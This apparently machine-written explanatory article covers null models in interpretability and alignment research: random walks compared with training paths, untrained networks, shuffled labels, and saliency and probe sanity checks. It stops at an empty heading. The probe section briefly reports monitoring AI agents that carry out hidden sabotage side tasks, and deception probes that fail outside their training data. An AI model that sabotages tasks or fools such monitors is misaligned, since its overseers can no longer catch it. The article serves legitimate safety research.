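# Null models in alignment research: testing findings against random walks, untrained networks and shuffled data

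## What a null model is and why findings about neural networks need one

A null model is a system or dataset that a researcher builds without a particular structure and then analyzes in the same way as the real one. If the analysis finds as much structure in the null model as in the real system or dataset, the finding is not yet evidence that the structure is there. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, need such comparisons because much of their evidence consists of patterns inside neural networks or during training. Anyone who searches a network with billions of adjustable numbers will find many patterns.

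### The dead salmon

The best-known example comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) describe putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge what emotion each person felt. Functional MRI tracks a blood-oxygen signal, which neuroscientists take as a sign of brain activity, in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. The team tested whether the signal in each voxel differed between the photographs and the rest periods. Their threshold, of a kind many laboratories then used, required a p-value below 0.001 in each voxel and clusters of at least three voxels. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

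A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. At a threshold of 0.001, about one voxel in a thousand will pass by chance, so 8,064 tests should yield about eight false positives. Sixteen is somewhat more than that, but noise in neighboring voxels tends to rise and fall together, partly because the software smooths the image, so false positives occur in clusters.

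Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and standard corrections for it existed well before 2009. One kind limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of any false positive across all the tests. Another limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. With either correction, the salmon's activity disappeared, even when the team relaxed the limit to 25 percent. When Bennett and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2010, they also reported how often researchers in their field used a correction. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 relevant articles from 2008 had used one, compared with 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections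 in fMRI.

The dead salmon is a null model because it had no thoughts about the photographs, so whatever the analysis found in it had to come from the analysis itself. The problem is often harder to fix with neural networks because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, some effects are far too large to be due to chance yet are just as strong in a network with random weights.

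### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. An image or a piece of text enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and applies a simple function to the results, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation, and the next layer takes it as input. The last layer produces the answer, such as a score for each kind of object that might be in the picture or a probability for each possible next word. The number, size and type of the layers make up the architecture.

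A network's weights start as random numbers, which is called random initialization. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error in its answers, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights and sometimes different abilities.

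The random weights of an untrained network scramble an input but don't necessarily erase it, so two similar images will often produce similar activations even though the network has learned nothing about images. A method that looks for structure in activations can therefore find real structure that was already in the data or comes from the architecture.

### Test statistics, permutation tests and p-values

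To compare a real case with a null model, a researcher needs a test statistic, a single number that can be computed on both, such as the accuracy of a classifier or the similarity between two pictures. The researcher computes it once on the real case and then on many draws from the null model, for example untrained networks, each with its own random weights.

In a permutation test the draws come from shuffling. Suppose that some activation is higher on average for true statements than for false ones. The researcher deals the labels "true" and "false" out again at random among the same statements and recalculates the difference, many times over. Every shuffle leaves the activations alone and uses the same number of each label. Only the pairing between them goes. If *B* is the number of draws and *b* is the number whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one, then

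p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

If none of 20 draws from the null model is as extreme as the real case, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. If one draw is as extreme, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. If none of 100 draws is as extreme, p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

The formula adds 1 to both b and B because, if the null is true, the real value is one more draw, equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values. Its chance of ranking highest is 1/(B + 1), which is never zero. Many researchers have used b/B instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives a formula for the resulting error rate. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, a test that uses b/B gives a false positive 2 times in 21, nearly twice the intended rate. The paper also gives an example from genetics, in which a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles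 each and no gene has any real effect. About 30 genes will still get a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple comparisons can change.

The number of draws has to grow with the number of tests. A researcher who tests 100 units of a network and applies the simplest correction, dividing 0.05 by 100, needs a p-value of 0.0005 or lower, which takes at least 1,999 draws.

A low p-value doesn't show how large an effect is or which null it was compared with. Suppose a classifier uses a network's activations to predict whether a film review is favorable, and its accuracy is 80 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the classifier beats chance by 30 points. But if the same classifier reaches 77 percent on untrained networks of the same architecture, training accounts for only 3 of those points. If a thousand untrained networks all fall between 76 and 78 percent, the p-value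 is about 0.001, so the effect is very unlikely to be luck, but it is still only 3 points. Researchers who map the wiring of brains treat significance and size as separate uses of a null. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* distinguishes inference, which yields a p-value, from benchmarking, which expresses the size of a feature relative to its size in randomized networks.

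### Kinds of null

Every null model leaves some structure in place. Ecologists have the same problem when they shuffle data about where species live, and *Randomization analyses in niche and distribution modeling* suggests asking what any such procedure changes, holds constant and measures. The table shows what the most common nulls in work on neural networks change and hold constant.

| Null | What it removes | What it keeps |
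|---|---|---|
| Random walk (a path of independent random steps) in place of a training path | Any pull from the data or the training goal | The number of steps and dimensions |
| Untrained network | Everything the network learned | The architecture and the inputs |
| Re-randomized network | The arrangement of the learned weights | The architecture, the inputs, and the mean and variance of the weights |
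| Shuffled data | The pairing, for instance of labels with inputs | The inputs and labels themselves |
| Repeated runs with new random seeds | Every difference between runs except luck | The data, architecture and training recipe |
| Random rewards, in training that scores a model's answers | The link between the score and a correct answer | The questions and the training procedure |
| Random direction, added to a model's activations to change its behavior | The meaning of the direction | Its length and the layer where it goes in |

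A null that keeps too little, like guessing, is too easy to beat. If it keeps too much, a sound method can look like a failure, as happened in one of the first large tests of an interpretability method against random networks.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of an image mattered to a network's decision. If the network labeled a photograph "cat", the map might highlight the ears. The simplest method computes the gradient, which is how much the score for "cat" would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Several refinements produce cleaner pictures. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients does something similar, but first averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the original. Guided BackProp discards negative values as it works backward through the layers. GradCAM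 makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image), and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the Guided BackProp one.

Researchers had tended to judge saliency methods by how sensible their maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing the methods against two nulls. In the model test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers separately. In the data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps ought to differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. The networks included Inception v3, a large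 image classifier, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The test statistics measured how similar the maps were before and after randomization, for example by correlating the rankings of the pixels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when the weights or the labels did. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the team randomized. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. After the team randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, were scrambled almost immediately, and the correlation fell to zero when signs were included.

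A saliency map can trace the input even when the network's weights are random. For example, a network might only multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. Its gradient is the list of weights, so random weights give a map of noise. But if the gradient is multiplied by the input, every black pixel becomes zero in the map, because its value in the input is zero. The map of a white digit on a black background will then trace the digit even if the weights are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the input's pattern into the map regardless of the weights, and found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

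Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which outlines sharp transitions in an image without using a network or training data. The output closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from Guided BackProp. The team attributed part of the resemblance to architecture. In a network with one small convolutional filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighboring units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch of sky and changes where the sky meets a roof, so edges show up even with a random filter. People also find edges meaningful, which may be why the maps convinced them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, wrote that such methods gave "the answer we wanted to hear", whether or not it was true.

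In 2023 Binder, Weber and colleagues questioned the randomization tests themselves in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They pointed to a conflict with another way of judging saliency maps, which is to blur the regions a map marks as important and measure how far the network's score drops. Guided BackProp clearly beat plain gradients, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients on the blurring test, but did worse than all of them under randomization.

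They traced the conflict partly to the similarity measure. A map of pure random noise has no correlation with any other map, so it scores as maximally sensitive to randomization even though it contains no information about the network. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which inflates their scores.

The other difficulty is that a network with random weights in its upper layers is a poor null, because it keeps much of the original network's behavior, so even a faithful map should change only to a limited extent. If the intact lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful map will leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Some architectures also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When the team randomized a single layer in such a network, the output scores still correlated with the original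 ones. Large activations also tend to dominate under random weights. The team proved that if every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in another group of equal size, the small ones have at most about a 3 percent chance of outweighing the large ones.

Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing a network's weights should change the explanation of what it does, but they object to ranking explanation methods by how much their maps change. They seem right that the test can show whether randomization affects a method's maps at all, but not which of two methods is better. Guided BackProp fails the test because its maps do not change when the upper layers are randomized, yet those maps pick out regions that matter to the intact network. These findings can both be true if those regions are largely the ones that the lower layers and the image itself make prominent.

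Later work has kept the test in this more modest role. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the standard metrics. *REPEAT* (2024) uses a newer version that compares the complexity of the maps, because a random network should give more scattered maps than a trained one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the original checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand.

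### Why safety work depends on such findings

A misleading saliency map misinforms the person who looks at it. Safety researchers now want to use findings about the inside of a network as alarms, where a mistake could let a dangerous action through. Their main tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations, such as whether a model believes what it is saying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests on AI agents with hidden side tasks, the best probes ranked a sabotaging step above an innocent one 98.7 percent of the time, slightly better than monitors that read only the agents' actions.

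A probe's accuracy depends on what it has learned to detect. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a deception probe can be near perfect on the kind of data it was trained on and worse than chance elsewhere, and that earlier probes tracked negation, writing style or how probable a text is. A probe that mostly detects the word "not" would probably do well on an untrained network too, because the word is in the input whatever the weights are. Comparing that probe only with guessing would not reveal the problem.

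## Training paths compared with random walks

Saliency maps and probes examine a network at one moment, while other research follows its weights through training. As a network with 25 million weights trains, it traces a path through a space of 25 million dimensions. Several researchers have reported that such paths are smooth curves that stay close to a plane or even a line. Training would then be much simpler than one would expect from the number of weights, and a handful of numbers might be enough to monitor it. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) proposes tracking a few of the directions in which the weights move during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) as an early warning that a model's capabilities are changing.

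A path of purely random steps also looks smooth and nearly flat under principal component analysis (PCA). Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated exactly how flat, which gives a baseline for judging later claims about training paths.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For a training path, each point is a snapshot of all the weights at one step. The researcher first subtracts the average snapshot from each one. The first component is the direction with the largest variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean along that direction. Each later component is the direction with the largest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A component's share of the total variance is called its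 explained variance. If two components explain 90 percent of the total, a two-dimensional plot shows nearly all the movement.

Eliana Lorch proposed plotting training paths with principal component analysis in 2016. In 2018, Hao Li and colleagues noted that the first two components captured most of the variance, which seems remarkably orderly for a path through a space of millions of dimensions.

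### The shape of a random walk

A random walk starts at zero and adds an independent random step each time:

x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

Here x_t is the position after t steps and ξ_t is the new step. The steps have mean zero, and we can choose the units so that their mean squared length is 1. The derivation assumes the walk has many more dimensions than steps.

In a high-dimensional space, random steps are almost at right angles to one another. With 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two steps is typically about 0.01. If each step has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem then makes the squared distance between two points on the walk almost exactly the number of steps between them. Random walks with the same number of steps therefore have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in their orientation.

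To find the components, stack the n positions as the rows of a matrix X and the n steps as the rows of a matrix R. Let S be the matrix that subtracts from each position the one before it. Then SX = R, so X = S⁻¹R. PCA needs only the dot products between positions, which are the entries of XXᵀ. Because the steps have length 1 and are at right angles, RRᵀ is the identity matrix and drops out:

XXᵀ = S⁻¹RRᵀS⁻ᵀ = (SᵀS)⁻¹

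The matrix SᵀS has 2 along its diagonal and −1 on either side, apart from one corner. Multiplying it by a list of numbers u therefore replaces each entry u_t with 2u_t − u_{t−1} − u_{t+1}. If the list is a wave, u_t = cos(πkt/n), the two neighbors add up to 2cos(πk/n) times u_t, and the result is

2[1 − cos(πk/n)] u_t

Multiplying the wave by the matrix only rescales it, so the wave is an eigenvector of the matrix and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Subtracting the average position selects the waves that are flat at both ends of the walk, which are the cosines with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove the result for long walks in a different way. They approximate the matrix with one whose rows are shifted copies of each other, because waves are always eigenvectors of such a matrix.

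The eigenvalues of the inverse matrix are the reciprocals, and they give the variance of each component up to a constant:

λ_k = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n² / (π²k²)

The approximation holds when k is small compared with n. Since the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, component k explains a share of the variance equal to

ρ_k = 6 / (π²k²)

| Component | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
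| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 89.0% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 90.7% |

The first twelve components explain about 95 percent of the variance, and just over 60 explain 99 percent. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions or steps, so the variance of a long random walk through 25 million dimensions is concentrated in as few components as that of one through 25 thousand.

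The eigenvectors also determine the shape of the plotted path. The walk's position along component k is a cosine in time that completes k half-cycles, so the first component runs from one extreme to the other, while the second goes out and comes back. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Other pairs give S-shapes and loops. All of these are Lissajous curves, which combine two oscillations. Since a random walk reaches the parabola's turning point halfway through, the same curve in a plot of training doesn't by itself show that the network went in one direction and then reorganized itself.

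Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the formulas on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The predicted and simulated cosines mostly differed by less than the width of the plotted lines. The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero average and finite variance, even if steps are larger in some directions than in others, as long as the steps spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

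### Momentum, drift and a pull toward a point

Training differs from a plain random walk partly because many optimizers use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Momentum moves some variance toward the first principal components in shorter walks, but leaves each component's share of the variance unchanged in long ones.

Drift, a small constant part in the same direction in every step, matters more because the constant parts add up while the random parts largely cancel. If the random part of each step is 1 unit long and the constant part is 0.1, then after 1,000 steps the drift has moved the walk 100 units and the random part only about 32. The first principal component then explains about 93 percent of the variance, compared with 61 percent without drift. In the limit of many steps, the first component points along the drift, and the others behave like those of a walk without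 drift.

A third variation adds a pull toward a point, which physicists call an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. It resembles training near a good solution, where the gradient pulls the weights toward the lowest error while the random choice of examples pushes them about. The rule is

x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t

where α sets the strength of the pull. With α = 0 this is a free walk, and with α = 1 every position is a fresh random draw.

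In one dimension, such a process keeps crossing the center. In thousands of dimensions it practically never returns there. A random step is almost always at right angles to the line leading back to the center, so it adds 1 to the squared distance r². The pull multiplies r² by (1 − α)². The two effects balance when

r² = (1 − α)²r² + 1, which gives r = 1/√(α(2 − α))

For α = 0.01, r² is 1/0.0199, or about 50, so the process settles about 7.1 step lengths from the center and wanders over a sphere of that radius. A free walk would cover a distance equal to the radius in about 50 steps. Averaging many of the process's positions would locate the center, but only over far more than 50 steps.

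When a random walk is pulled toward a fixed point, PCA of its early phase looks like that of a free walk. Once the walk has wandered long enough over a sphere around that point, the first several components have roughly equal variance. If the pull is strong in some directions and weak in others, the weakly pulled directions dominate the PCA, because the walk moves almost freely along them. A network whose important weights have settled can therefore still produce the PCA curves of a random walk.

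### Comparison with two trained models

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared the theory with two real models. The first was a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, which they trained for 10,000 steps. The second was ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, which they trained for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet. PCA on all of ResNet-50's weights was impractical, so they randomly projected them into 30,000 dimensions. For both models, they recorded every step in three windows, at the start, middle and end of training, and took sparser snapshots throughout.

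At first, the linear model moved in a more directed way than a random walk. By the middle of training, its components after the first had flattened out, as in an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. ResNet-50's path looked like a random walk with strong drift. Its first component held more variance than the theory predicts, especially at the end, but the rest followed the random-walk pattern closely. The plotted curves almost matched those of the simulated walk, although the ends of the parabola turned slightly outward and the resemblance was weaker late in training.

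This ResNet-50 classified 71 percent of new images correctly, so it had clearly learned something. But PCA of its training path showed little more than movement in a consistent direction. The other components traced smooth curves, and a random walk would produce about the same ones.

The plots of the whole run had longer tails than those of a plain random walk, because networks take larger steps early on. To test that explanation, the two researchers trained a linear regression on artificial data, measured how fast its steps shrank, and simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. The plots of the regression's training path and the simulated walk looked very similar.

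### Grokking and the one-dimensional path

In grokking, a small network memorizes its training examples but fails on new ones until, often thousands of steps later, it quickly learns to answer those too. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained transformers of about 290,000 weights on six operations in arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 97. The networks grokked on four of the six, after roughly 1,900 to 3,400 steps. Xu saved the attention matrices, each with 16,384 weights, every 100 steps and applied PCA to their paths.

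In the grokking runs, the first component explained 68 to 83 percent of the variance, and Xu describes the movement as essentially one-dimensional. Xu also compares the runs with a random-walk null, which many papers on the subject omit. For every operation, the first component was 5 to 20 standard deviations above the null, and Xu takes this as confirmation that the concentration is genuine.

The test rules out a walk without drift, but that is a weak null model. Nearly all successful training has some drift, because the weights must get from a random start to a place where the error is low. A driftless walk puts 61 percent of its variance in the first component, compared with 68 to 83 percent for the training paths. A steady drift could account for the whole difference. A run of 3,000 steps yields about 30 snapshots, and on a path of that length, drift between 13 and 30 percent as long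 as the random part of each move would produce the same 68 to 83 percent.

Some of the drift may not come from the data. Xu's grokking runs used strong weight decay, which at the paper's settings shrinks every weight by 0.1 percent per step. This alone would reduce the starting weights to about 5 percent of their size in 3,000 steps, moving them in a straight line toward zero whatever the network learns. Runs without weight decay also had moderately high first components, although almost none generalized. Training the same networks with weight decay on shuffled labels would show how much of the concentration depends on learning the arithmetic.

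Large z-scores (distances from the null's average, in standard deviations) add little here, because random walks in high dimensions are so alike. For simple walks in 16,384 dimensions, the first component's share varies by only about 0.3 percentage points from one walk to the next. A training path with a share of 64 percent would be only 3 points above the null's average but would have a z-score above 10. By that measure, Xu's results should have z-scores even higher than 20. Xu's null walks must therefore have varied more or had a higher average share, but the paper reports neither figure and does not explain how it generated the walks.

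Xu also tested the idea more directly by intervening in training. From step 500 on, Xu weakened the part of each gradient that lay outside 16 leading directions of the path. Weakening it by 25 to 75 percent delayed grokking. Removing it prevented grokking in all 12 runs, so the directions with most of the variance were not enough for the network to learn the rule.

As a control, Xu repeated this with 16 random directions. Partial weakening then changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps, which Xu reads as evidence that the leading directions are special. But 16 random directions out of 290,000 contain less than 1 percent of a typical gradient's length, so the control shrinks almost the whole gradient by the same factor. The optimizer used here, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels uniform shrinking. The control may therefore have barely changed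 the training, which would make it too easy to beat. Full removal is a fairer comparison, and in that test the random directions also prevented grokking.

### Low dimensions without a random-walk baseline

Other recent papers report the number of dimensions without comparing it with a random walk. In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, Xu (2026) trained small attention-only transformers to add up marked numbers in a sequence. Three or four components explained 90 percent of the variance in the path of an attention matrix. The paper gives no baseline for this number, although it uses random subspaces as a baseline for another measurement, how much the order of two training steps matters. A random walk without drift needs six components to explain the same share of the variance, and a modest drift would reduce that to three or four.

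Xu also points out that the low-dimensional surface had the same number of dimensions across random seeds but different orientations, and suggests that it is therefore an intrinsic geometric object. Random walks also have almost the same shape as one another but point in different directions, so agreement between seeds does not help to tell training from a random walk.

Xu's *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* reports a still higher concentration in its multi-task experiments. When networks learned three arithmetic operations at once, the first component explained 90 to 97 percent of the variance. The paper describes measuring the path from its starting point and does not mention subtracting the average. Without that subtraction, the first component of a driftless random walk explains 8/π², or about 81 percent, of the variance, so the baseline would be 81 percent instead of the usual 61.

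This paper also tests whether a network still works when it is rebuilt using only the part of the total weight change that lies along the first few components. Two to six components restored at least 95 percent of the original accuracy. Compressing each weight matrix separately with a standard method did much worse. Keeping the 64 strongest directions per matrix left accuracies between 3 and 87 percent in the two smaller models. Xu concludes that the path of training contains information about the solution that is not apparent from the final weights alone.

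A working network is better evidence than a share of variance, but this comparison is uneven. The end of the path is one of the points in the analysis, so the leading components recover most of it almost automatically. Even for a driftless random walk, five components measured from the start recover 96 percent of the squared length of the total displacement. In the smaller models, the 64 directions per matrix kept about 90 percent of the squared weight change. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from how much of the change each method kept. Matching the two methods on that amount would settle the question.

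Researchers can also estimate dimension from a single logged number, such as the overall size of the weights. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (Karlov and Kravatskiy, 2026) tests whether a drop in this estimate reveals that someone has frozen or pruned part of a network during training. Its nulls are unchanged runs and rescaled or smoothed copies of the logs, which suit a question about interventions better than a random walk would. It also tests a much simpler statistic, the average change in weight size from one step to the next. When the timing of the intervention varied, the simple statistic caught every case with no false alarms, while the dimension estimate missed some and raised alarms in unchanged runs.

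### Compressing text into one vector

The most careful recent use of a random-walk null concerns a path of input vectors rather than model weights. A language model reads each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of a few thousand numbers. "Cramming" means adjusting one such vector, with the model's weights frozen, until the model reproduces a whole passage from it. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) lengthened the passage one token at a time and started each search from the previous solution. The successive vectors form a path, and 30 to 100 principal components explained 99 percent of its variance, although the vectors had 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions.

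To find out how much of this was trivial, the team built a random walk for each path. Each walk used the same jump lengths as the real path, but in shuffled order and random directions. This preserved the mix of a few large jumps and many small ones, which can by itself make a path look low-dimensional.

| Model | Average points on the path | Components for 99%, real path | Components for 99%, random walk |
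|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million weights | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 |

In the three smaller models, the real paths needed 11 to 18 percent fewer components than the random walks. Most of their low dimensionality therefore comes from adding up steps, with perhaps a little from extra smoothness. In the largest model, the real path needed 83 components, which is small compared with 4,096 but about 60 percent more than the random walk needed. The largest model comes from a different family, so the reversal may not be due to size alone.

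Tarasov and colleagues suspected that the path lingers in one region and then leaps to another. They first compared it with a smooth curve, but every path was much more uneven than the curve, including those that turned out not to linger. They then used a stricter null that kept the real jumps and shuffled only their order. If small jumps come in runs, the sizes of neighboring jumps should correlate more in the real order than in the shuffled one. The correlation was about zero in the two smallest models, 0.11 at 1.7 billion weights and 0.44 at 8 billion. At 8 billion, each of the 50 text samples exceeded the 95th percentile of its own shuffles, compared with 10 percent of samples in the smallest model.

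The team also measured each jump by the number of optimization steps it took rather than its distance. With this measure, the correlation was positive in all four models and grew only mildly with model size, from 0.16 to 0.29. The share of samples that passed still rose from 38 to 100 percent. The team attributes most of that rise to longer paths, which make the same modest correlation easier to detect.

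The low dimensionality was also a property of the path, not of the set of possible solutions. From the same starting vector, different learning rates (the size of each adjustment) led to vectors that reproduced the passage equally well. These vectors were about one and a half times as far from each other as from the start, in largely unrelated directions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, raising the learning rate increased the number of components from 41 to 187 with no lasting gain in how much text the vector stored. The number of dimensions measured along one path therefore depends heavily on how the optimizer moves.

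### Phantom oscillations

The same mathematics can mislead researchers who apply PCA to other kinds of data. In 2023, the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn described "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA produces from data that contain no oscillation. They arise from noise, smooth change over time or space, or small shifts between observations. They are recognizable because each component has its own frequency and the slower waves explain more of the variance, as also happens with a random walk.

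In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds a nucleus together, from the number of protons and neutrons. The network learned a vector for each number, and in the first three principal components these vectors formed a helix, with the numbers in order along it. Neighboring numbers have similar physics, so their vectors should change smoothly. Smooth change is one cause of phantom waves, so the helix could have been an artifact.

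The team gave two reasons to think the structure was real. First, the network retained most of its accuracy when they kept only the first few components and passed the result through the rest of the network. Second, the patterns differed from those expected of noise. For example, the vectors for even and odd numbers of protons separated, as expected from physics, because nucleons (protons and neutrons) tend to pair up.

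The accuracy test shows that the network uses these components, but not that their wavy shape is meaningful. A smooth ordering of the numbers would also help with prediction, and PCA would still turn it into waves. The split between even and odd numbers is stronger evidence because it alternates at every step, which is the fastest possible oscillation, whereas the slowest oscillations come first in phantom waves. A helix also needs two components with the same frequency, and a random walk gives each component a different one. Running the same PCA on simulated vectors that change just as smoothly, but at random, would test the argument directly.

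Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, cite the work on random walks and phantom oscillations as a reason for care with PCA of time series. They trained networks to continue sequences of numbers generated by hidden linear rules. Two ideal strategies are known for this task. One works for any rule, and the other relies on memorizing the rules in the training data. The researchers applied PCA to the networks' answers instead of their weights, then marked where each ideal strategy would lie, without using those points to compute the components. They could then interpret the curves by their position relative to the two strategies, which gave the curves a meaning that a random walk could not supply.

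For networks trained on an intermediate number of rules, the path bent toward the general strategy before turning to the memorizing one. A random walk would bend too, but nothing would steer it toward a point that the researchers had calculated separately. The two plotted components explained only 27.5 percent of the variance, so points that look close in the plot could actually be far apart. The team therefore also measured distances using all the answers, and tested the networks on rules from outside the training data. The error on those rules fell and then rose again, as expected if a network first learns the general strategy and later switches to memorizing.

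## Probes tested on untrained networks and shuffled labels

Researchers often test whether a network represents a property, such as the grammar of a sentence or the layout of a game board, by using a probe to predict that property from the network's activations. If the probe is accurate, they conclude that the network has learned to represent the property.

Accuracy above guessing shows only that the property can be decoded. To find out whether the network learned it, a researcher has to run the same probe on an untrained network. No probe can show whether the network uses the property to produce its output. To test that, the researcher has to remove or change the information and check that the output degrades more than it does after a random change of the same size.

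### Why an untrained network can pass

To build a probe for tense, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through a network whose weights stay fixed, saves the activations from one layer and labels each sentence "past" or "present". A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "past" if the total is positive. The researcher trains the probe on some of the sentences and scores it by its accuracy on the rest. Some researchers instead use a small neural network with a hidden layer as the probe, which can find more complicated patterns.

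Random weights leave such a probe plenty to work with. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W of independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/m, where m is the number of units in the layer. The squared length of Wx then equals that of x on average, and typically differs from it by a fraction √(2/m), or about 6 percent for 512 units. The same is true of the difference between two inputs, so inputs that were far apart stay far apart. If the layer has at least as many units as the input has numbers, some matrix W⁺ almost certainly undoes W exactly. A linear probe with weights v on the input then has an exact equivalent on the random layer:

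vᵀx = (vᵀW⁺)(Wx)

Turning negative numbers into zero loses some of this information, but a wide layer keeps most of it. The untrained network passes on the words without adding any knowledge of language, and words like "yesterday" and "walked" are good clues to tense.

### Sentence encoders with random weights

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) measured the extent of this in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They wrote ten probing tasks with 100,000 training sentences each and applied them to encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. Some encoders had been trained on translation or other tasks, and others had random weights. All of them received word vectors already trained on large amounts of text. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, for a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word.

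| Task | Commonest answer | Average of the word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Whether two neighboring words have traded places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
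| Whether an odd word has replaced the original | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Whether two clauses have traded places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

Training the encoder added 0.3 points on tense. Averaging the word vectors did about as well, because verbs in the same sentence tend to share a tense. In 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. Training made it much harder to recover which words a sentence contained, so a score below the untrained encoder's doesn't mean that training failed.

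The average of the word vectors ignores word order, so it scored close to chance on the last three tasks. The untrained encoder did much better. A recurrent network multiplies earlier words by its weights more often than later ones, so even random weights preserve some information about each word's position. Position alone should not reveal an odd word, though, and Conneau and colleagues could only suggest that something else about the architecture helps. In a comparison with human judges, the untrained encoder's probe also made different errors from theirs, marking 83 percent of sentences as altered when only about half were.

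A year later, *No Training Required* (2019) reported that random encoders come closest to trained ones on tasks that mostly require detecting certain words. In both studies, the null models kept the trained word vectors, so comparing them with trained encoders measured what training the encoder adds. Some of the information that the untrained encoders seemed to capture came from the earlier training of those vectors.

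### Control tasks and selectivity

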